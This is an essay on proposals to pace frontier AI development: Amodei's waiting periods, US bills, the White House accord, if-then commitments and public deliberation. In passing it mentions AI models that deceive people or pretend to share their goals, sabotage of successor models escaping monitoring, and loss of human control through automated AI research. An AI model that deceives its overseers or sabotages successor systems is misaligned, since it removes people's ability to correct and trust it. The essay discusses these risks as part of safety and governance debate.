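Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down, but in his September essay Dario Amodei called for slowing down now and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

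Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and outlined a law based on five principles. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
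- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The wait starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency can lengthen it substantially.
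- **Pacing the frontier.** When a model reaches certain levels of capability, the company can't train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest of these ideas, at least from the head of a large AI company. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years for tasks like filtering training data, and nobody needs to ban that. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. AI can't yet do this, but he thinks it may be able to soon. A waiting period sets a limit without requiring anyone to decide which research tasks are too dangerous to automate.

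### What the companies have offered

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its safety and security staff can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month.

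The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety and security work was not far enough along by then. Parekh adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security and is moving over 100 more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

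Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits the same day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also counts OpenAI as wanting to pace AI development.

Companies can only share a limit on capability if they measure capability the same way. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which normally shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower figures. Perplexity can still distinguish between very good models when several score nearly 100% on other tests. But companies also improve models by having them practise tasks, which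 can make them much better at hacking or research without making them better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss such progress.

### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period for safety testing needs a start date, which is hard to set because companies keep adjusting a model throughout training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that each time a company saves a version it might want to use, it should send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies that exact version without revealing how it works. The wait would start on the day the auditor receives the code. Until it ended, the company could test the version and keep training it but couldn't put it to work. The wait might last 10 days at first and later rise to 90, since some faults take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could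 let the company use one version early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

The company's researchers can still use older models during the wait, which limits how much time it gives society. Assuming capability grows smoothly, the table shows how capable the best model they are allowed to use for research would be compared with the company's newest model.

| Length of wait | Capability doubles every 6 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
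|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 95% | 90% |
| 60 days | 80% | 63% |
| 90 days | 71% | 50% |
| 9 months | 35% | 13% |

The AI Futures Project gives the nine-month wait as an example. A wait of the same length restricts research more when progress is faster, because the models it rules out are further ahead of those it allows.

The group has also estimated how much delay Amodei's proposal would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would add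 only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn. The two analyses share the model's mistakes, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the results are. Even so, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", and the 60-day wait alone would apparently provide a third of a year. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the fifth principle could stop a model for much longer, but both would depend on decisions that officials haven't yet made.

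### Time for research and time for the public

Slowing AI development could give researchers time to make AI safer, and give citizens and their representatives time to decide what they want. In the September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down mostly for the sake of safety, and discusses public deliberation in one sentence near the end.

The November principles are similar. The duty to disclose serious incidents would inform voters, and embedded evaluators might too, if the law let them publish their findings. But a wait would end after a fixed number of days or when an agency was satisfied, whether or not a legislature had considered the new model. Under the fifth principle, a company gets permission to continue by improving safety and security. Anthropic's delays follow the same logic, since it moved staff to technical work.

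This is a reasonable priority for a company, because its engineers can make a model safer but can't deliberate on behalf of the public. OpenAI's statement in June dealt more directly with who should decide, though democratic governments can make decisions their citizens know little about.

Time set aside for research can pass without the public knowing. If a company trains a model, waits 90 days and announces nothing, voters learn no more than they would have without the wait. A legislature could fix this with little effort by requiring the company to announce the model and describe its abilities when the wait begins. The announcement could alert rivals and attackers, so the company might have to leave out some details. The US government has so far favored secrecy. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that Trump's June order has agencies use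 a classified process to set the threshold for models the government may review.

### What slower growth does to beliefs

Slower progress would help the public's beliefs catch up, but a short delay would do very little. In the earlier lag model, if people again correct their beliefs at a rate (k) of 1 per year, slowing capability growth from a doubling every three months to one every year would raise the public's estimate of capability from 27% to 59% of its true level. A doubling every two years would raise it to 74%.

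Belief would approach its new level gradually, at a rate of k + g. After a switch from three-month to yearly doublings, half of the improvement would occur in about five months. If growth stopped, g would be zero and the shortfall would shrink in proportion to e^(−kt). The table shows public belief at the end of a complete halt that follows three-month doublings.

| Length of halt | Public belief as a share of the truth |
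|---|---:|
| No halt | 27% |
| 14 days | 29% |
| 60 days | 38% |
| 90 days | 43% |
| 1 year | 73% |
| 2 years | 90% |

These figures overstate what Amodei's proposals would achieve, because they assume that growth stops, and a waiting period would only slow it. They also depend on the invented value of k. If people think in doublings instead, a one-year halt would raise belief from 6% of the truth to about 36%. In both versions, the public would form a fairly accurate picture of AI in roughly the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

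A slowdown might change how quickly public opinion corrects. People learn about AI largely because companies keep releasing startling models, so a quiet year could push AI out of the news and slow that correction. A slowdown that Congress debated publicly might instead speed it up. Anyone designing a pause for the public's benefit would have to plan hearings, published tests and perhaps citizens' assemblies.

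### The White House accord

The federal government's main response to the September calls for pacing was an agreement that does not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The accord covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports.

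The companies said it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the firms should police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

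The accord does almost nothing for public deliberation, since the auditors report to company boards. It has had some practical effect, though. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That is much faster than any of the bills in Congress would allow, but the president can also drop the deadline because no law sets it.

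### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other outside groups wanted more than companies had promised. In a letter to Senate leaders, they asked Congress to have the government set binding safety standards and to leave states free to go further (ARI, 2026).

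Hashim and colleagues identify three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
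| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for companies | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator may limit growth in capability |

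The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally backed it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the act on 19 November, and the sponsors had a draft bill about two weeks later.

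The draft is the first serious attempt to limit the pace of AI development through American law. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the resources they put into developing models. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

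The bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until about July 2028. During those 18 months, capability would grow eightfold if it doubled every six months and 64-fold if it doubled every three. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone slows progress, so the power to pace development could come too late to affect the advance it was mainly meant to address. The emergency orders would help only if the secretary was willing to stop a leading American company on uncertain evidence.

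### Would China catch up?

The most common objection in Washington to slowing AI development is that China would keep going. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject a full pause. He also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter export controls to protect that lead.

The size of the lead over China matters more than whether it exists. Parekh reports that Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months. The models predict that a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a delay of roughly two to five months, which would fit within that lead. Amodei says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay that long would mostly exceed the lead unless the controls slowed China too or China agreed to slow down. His proposals could therefore be carried out without losing the lead at about the scale he has specified, but not at the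 scale he thinks would do the most good.

Export controls might also make an agreement harder to reach if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States wanted to slow only China. The controls could instead give the United States something to trade in negotiations. The two countries have begun to cooperate in a small way. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

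### Who should set the pace?

Sacks accuses large companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules only they can afford to follow. This charge is weaker against the November principles than against AI regulation in general, because small companies that aren't near the frontier would be exempt. But a small company that reached the frontier would face the full cost of compliance, so the rules could still protect the leaders from new rivals.

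Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government should be able to block models, that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that following the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism. Either way, legislators would do better to judge Anthropic by the bills it lobbies for than by his essays.

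Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. Like Karpf, Sacks distrusts Amodei's motives, but he is satisfied with companies policing themselves, while Karpf wants the government to use its existing powers more aggressively.

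Karpf's argument about embedded evaluators is the most specific. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. AI companies advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who works beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If the industry's backers match those salaries, evaluators may not want to upset them. Karpf thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

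METR's experience at Anthropic provides evidence for both sides. METR took no payment, and it publicly disagreed with parts of the company's August risk report. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can't tell the public what the company wants to hide. Amodei's November proposal answers part of the objection by making access a legal duty. The SAFE AI Act would go further by using government staff, though the government would find it even harder than METR to match the companies' salaries.

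### A pause and a treaty

Other critics think pacing within one country is far too weak. Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if each were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

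The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's principles but disagrees with him about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland writes that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. The group would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than set safety thresholds for each model, as Amodei proposes. Officials can at least measure computing power, but they can't yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough.

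The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The group would accept either of two kinds of deal. Plan A, from its scenario *AI 2040*, is an international effort to slow the frontier alongside other policies. In the scenario, countries coordinate before the United States has serious rules of its own, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

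Plan S, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned research that moved towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, so the countries wouldn't have to trust each other. If China refused any deal and seemed determined to race, the group would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

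Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. It would be hard to arrange because the Senate would have to approve a treaty and inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres. But he also thinks frontier AI could become catastrophically dangerous within a year, and the steps he has spelled out would delay its development by a few months at most. If the AI Futures Project is right that safety needs many more years, those steps would mainly be practice for a larger slowdown.

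An immediate pause would be another major decision made before most people had a settled view. In polls, Americans want AI development to slow down but not to stop. If the pause had an expiry date, voters could use the time to consider whether to extend it, and it would be easier to reverse than a decision to let AI systems run AI research. That advantage would depend on what China did in the meantime, because the United States could lift its pause at any time but might not be able to recover a lost lead.

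## Can society prepare its decisions in advance?

Even if nobody slows AI down, people can prepare for some decisions before a capability jump. Companies can release models step by step, so people get used to them, and publish what they know about coming dangers. Governments and companies can agree in advance what to do if AI reaches a certain capability, and citizens can think about the choices before anyone has to make them. None of this requires China's cooperation. AI companies have tried much of it since 2023, with mixed results.

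### Releasing models step by step

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the best-known argument for gradual release. It argues that if a company releases successively more powerful models, people can experience their benefits and drawbacks, governments can write rules, and the public can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". If a company instead developed AGI in secret, society might have only one chance to get things right.

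This argument depends on progress being fairly smooth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if AGI arrived in a single leap, developers could only practise for it by treating today's models with far more caution than they seem to need. The company now thinks progress is continuous, so the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release would therefore help least if there were a large jump in capabilities.

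OpenAI traces its strategy of gradual release to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it initially withheld. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the worry behind that decision misplaced but says it led the company to discover the strategy. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He argues that GPT-2's staged release was already an example of gradual release, which can include holding a model back for a while.

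The release of ChatGPT is the best evidence that releasing models can affect public opinion, since concern about AI in the United States jumped within months. But later releases of much better models hardly changed Pew's measure of concern. Releasing models seems to make people notice AI but do little to keep them informed about how capable it has become.

Releases may also intensify competition. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He wrote that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one model and wait until people had adapted before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had meanwhile moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2043 to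 2031. Alexander thought they had probably overreacted, but if they were right, safety researchers had lost twelve of their remaining twenty years.

Alexander also considered a defence of moving fast. If an early model did something frightening, people would have more time to respond than if the first scare came just before superintelligence. He was sceptical because this requires companies and governments to behave well after the scare. The Hugging Face hack was roughly the kind of event he described. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, but Congress has not yet passed a law in response.

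OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that releases might someday accelerate an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans. Suppose that, in the invented 36-month timetable used earlier, gradual release eliminated the two months people need to notice a change, but competition shortened the doubling time from six months to five. Capability would then grow 111-fold in the remaining 34 months, compared with 64-fold in the original 36. Shortening the doubling time by about ten days would be enough to cancel the benefit of gradual release. Nobody has measured how much releases speed up rivals, so this example shows only that the acceleration could easily outweigh the time saved.

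### Models that companies keep to themselves

In 2026 Anthropic stopped releasing its best models to everyone at once. In April it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, as a "gated research preview". Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards against hacking, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This was a reasonable way to release a model gradually, because defenders got access first and the public didn't wait long.

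On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The public would then have to judge those models by their effects. Unreleased models have already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and carried out the Hugging Face hack. A nurse or a legislator can learn from such events that a powerful model exists, but not much about what else it can do.

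In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He points out that when progress speeds up, the same delay before release hides more of it. Preparing a model for customers also takes work that could go into research, and each release that threatens more jobs may provoke the public or the government. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon has little reason to accept these drawbacks for a bit more revenue now.

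Patel wants to change Amodei's proposed waiting period so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. Companies could still add safeguards and make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building the next one, because a company that can't detect when a model is helping a terrorist can't be confident of detecting sabotage of its successor.

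That argument about monitoring is strong, but it doesn't cover every case. Millions of strangers would try to trick a public model into helping with weapons, while a company's researchers presumably wouldn't, so a model could be fairly safe inside the company and still be unsafe to release. But Patel's rule, unlike a private 90-day wait, would let outsiders find out for themselves what the model can do before it helps to build another.

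### Publishing information early

Companies can also inform people about a model without letting them use it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why safety advocates initially concentrated on this. They expected AI to transform nearly every area of policy within a few years, but judged only by what it could do at the time, it resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. They therefore asked for measures that would allow a fast response later, including transparency laws such as California's SB 53, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects jobs.

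Transparency had helped officials see a danger, but it hadn't given them the power to stop a release. By June, Amodei thought this was no longer enough, because Mythos Preview had shown that the dangers were real. He wanted mandatory testing for four of them: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

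Amodei also warned against making policy too far ahead of the evidence. He wrote that the most powerful systems might eventually need controls like those on nuclear materials, but that policy should address the dangers emerging today. Three months later he called for slower development, and in November he proposed a speed limit that his June plan had lacked. If Congress had immediately passed the June plan, he would have wanted to amend it within half a year. His caution about premature rules is sensible when evidence arrives slowly, but at this pace it leads to rules that always lag behind the evidence.

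Published information also goes out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the danger from its models and explain its decisions. If capability doubles every three months, it grows two- to fourfold between reports. Usefully, the reports can cover models that only the company uses, but the company can redact the reports, and few citizens will read them.

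Officials seem to respond more to demonstrations than to documents. In a February review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", despite more than two years of published tests by several companies. Two months later, Mythos Preview alarmed senior officials. The earlier documents did little to make AI safety a priority, though they may still have helped, since specialists need such material to draft bills.

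### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government names a capability, or "tripwire", and promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches it. In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then reliably prevent users from getting such advice and protect the model's weights from terrorists. If it can't do both, it must not deploy or even store the model.

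Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because that would mean letting people make weapons. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and can act when the results suggest that a model is getting close. This leaves a margin for error, though a large jump in a model's abilities could exceed it.

Such a promise doesn't require people to agree about the future. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away will expect the promise to bring important protections soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive will expect the promise to require little more than some testing. Companies and officials can therefore agree on what to do before they know whose product the decision will affect.

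Karnofsky expected companies to experiment with voluntary promises first, and thought governments might be able to turn the practical ones into regulations within about two years. He warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits. He also suggested that early promises could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was about to overtake it.

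### Did the promises hold?

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Several of the promises came under pressure in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It introduced the stricter safeguards it had promised for models that might help with weapons |
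| May 2025 | Anthropic | It excluded more kinds of insider threat from the security standard for those models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | It revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | It announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research |

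The weapons safeguards are the clearest success. Anthropic built software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, partly because its own policy required it, and activated it without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could do this alone and at a reasonable cost. It also narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, excluding threats from all sophisticated insiders rather than only the most capable ones working for a foreign state (Anthropic).

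The promises that were harder to keep did not last. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued less responsible developers could take the lead if it paused while others continued. It turned some of its stronger security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind, and the commitment to pause was valuable because the company, too, could come to want a different course.

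Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think this broke a promise. Williams and Freund note that a footnote had always allowed an exception, at first only in an extreme emergency and in a later version whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Both views seem partly right. The footnote did allow an exception, but Anthropic had publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it didn't correct people who took that as binding.

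OpenAI's version of the escape clause has more conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement would let outsiders see the change, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether it had met the other two conditions.

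Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer rule out a high level of danger, but the tests weren't enough to confirm it. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

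A developer that takes on a burdensome duty when it crosses a threshold also has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's arguments for the new policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

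When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the higher threshold, it was describing its overall progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document dated one day earlier said the company's newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The announcement may also have come months late, given the doubts METR raised about the July models. Under the February version of the policy, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals on its own safety roadmap, and it could miss those goals without breaking a commitment.

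Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign. Anthropic lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and some added outside review or clearer definitions. The company also delayed its next model in November, though no promise required it to. Still, if the company can rewrite a commitment as the threshold approaches, people can't rely on that commitment in place of their own timely judgment.

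*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines what if-then commitments people would have written in 2020. It suggests they would have asked for a pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals, and argues that models have since done such things or come close. Hindsight makes it easy to choose triggers that AI has already met, and some fears from that period were exaggerated. But the exercise shows how quickly people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a written trigger at least leaves a record of what they used to think.

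### Laws that are ready before the emergency

A law is harder for a company to rewrite. Transformer described a 2024 proposal for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) suggests that public bodies use similar triggers to automatically start stricter access controls, independent review or a suspension, though nobody has tested this framework.

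Governments already use automatic triggers in other fields. Since 1970, US law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level, without Congress having to notice the problem or vote again. But Congress has usually added emergency programmes in severe recessions, partly because the automatic ones were too small or started too late. Unemployment is also much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model.

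A government can instead draft a bill in advance and hold it until it is needed. British officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill after a 2016 exercise and later used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which the government introduced on 19 March 2020 and which became law six days later. Parliament had very little time to examine more than 300 pages of new powers, and ministers imposed the lockdown mainly under a 1984 public health law. The draft saved a lot of time, but the older law, which was already in force, was more useful for the most urgent decision.

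The AI bills now in Congress could serve as such drafts even if they fail this session. Anthropic has promised proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as the risk rises. Amodei suggests preparing for AI's benefits in a similar way, by having medical regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of a slow experiment, so that they can approve the method as soon as it works. A prepared rule can still be wrong, for the reasons Collingridge gave. Legislators can reduce that danger by settling procedural questions in advance, such as who tests a model and who can stop it, and leaving the list of dangerous capabilities to an agency that can update it quickly.

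### Letting citizens think first

All these plans leave open how the public would decide what it wants. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should democratically set the limits for AI systems, but admitted they didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are two possible ways to prepare decisions in advance. In both, organisers select ordinary people at random, give them balanced information, and let them question experts and talk in small groups. An assembly usually writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask participants the same questions before and after these discussions, and ideally also ask a comparison group that didn't attend, to estimate what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue.

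Opinions can change a great deal in a few days. In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters together near Dallas for four days. Over that time, the share of Republican participants who supported making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live and work in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Most voters already had strong views on immigration, so views on AI rules might change at least as easily.

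Organisers have also used these methods for AI, though mostly for narrower questions than whether to slow it down. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. In 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll about chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI more generally.

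Taiwan shows how quickly a government can use the results. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online to discuss scams and false information, including fake advertisements made with AI. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that put new duties on advertising platforms. Scams were already a prominent problem, so the meeting wasn't the only reason the law passed quickly.

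The main weakness is that only the participants get time to think. Everyone else still has to decide whether to trust them, and politicians can ignore them. The outcome also depends on who speaks. At the Harvard event described earlier, a different pair of speakers might have lowered the audience's estimate of existential risk instead of raising it.

### Can AI speed up deliberation?

AI could let many more people take part. In a 2024 study in *Science*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to choose the best. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to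 those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

That advantage over people is modest, but the system could offer it to thousands of groups at once. It didn't check facts, though, so a group could agree on a well-written statement that was false. Agreement on a decision about AI is useful only if the participants understand what the models can do.

A system that helps people think can also influence what they believe. Fortune (2025) mentions research at Cornell and MIT that found that talking to a chatbot led people to doubt conspiracy theories. In that experiment, with 2,190 Americans, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging if the chatbot is right, but a similar conversation might also weaken a true belief.

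A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, gives more reason to worry. They tested how well 19 AI models could persuade almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Special training and instructions made the models considerably more persuasive. But the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, so a model that changes many minds may not inform people well.

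In the month it added its escape clause, OpenAI also downgraded its tests for whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Fortune reports that critics objected to making these tests voluntary. The conflict of interest would be especially serious if citizens used a company's chatbot to decide how strictly to regulate that company. Organisers could use models from several developers, publish the instructions they gave them, and test participants' knowledge before and after. They should also run some groups without AI for comparison.

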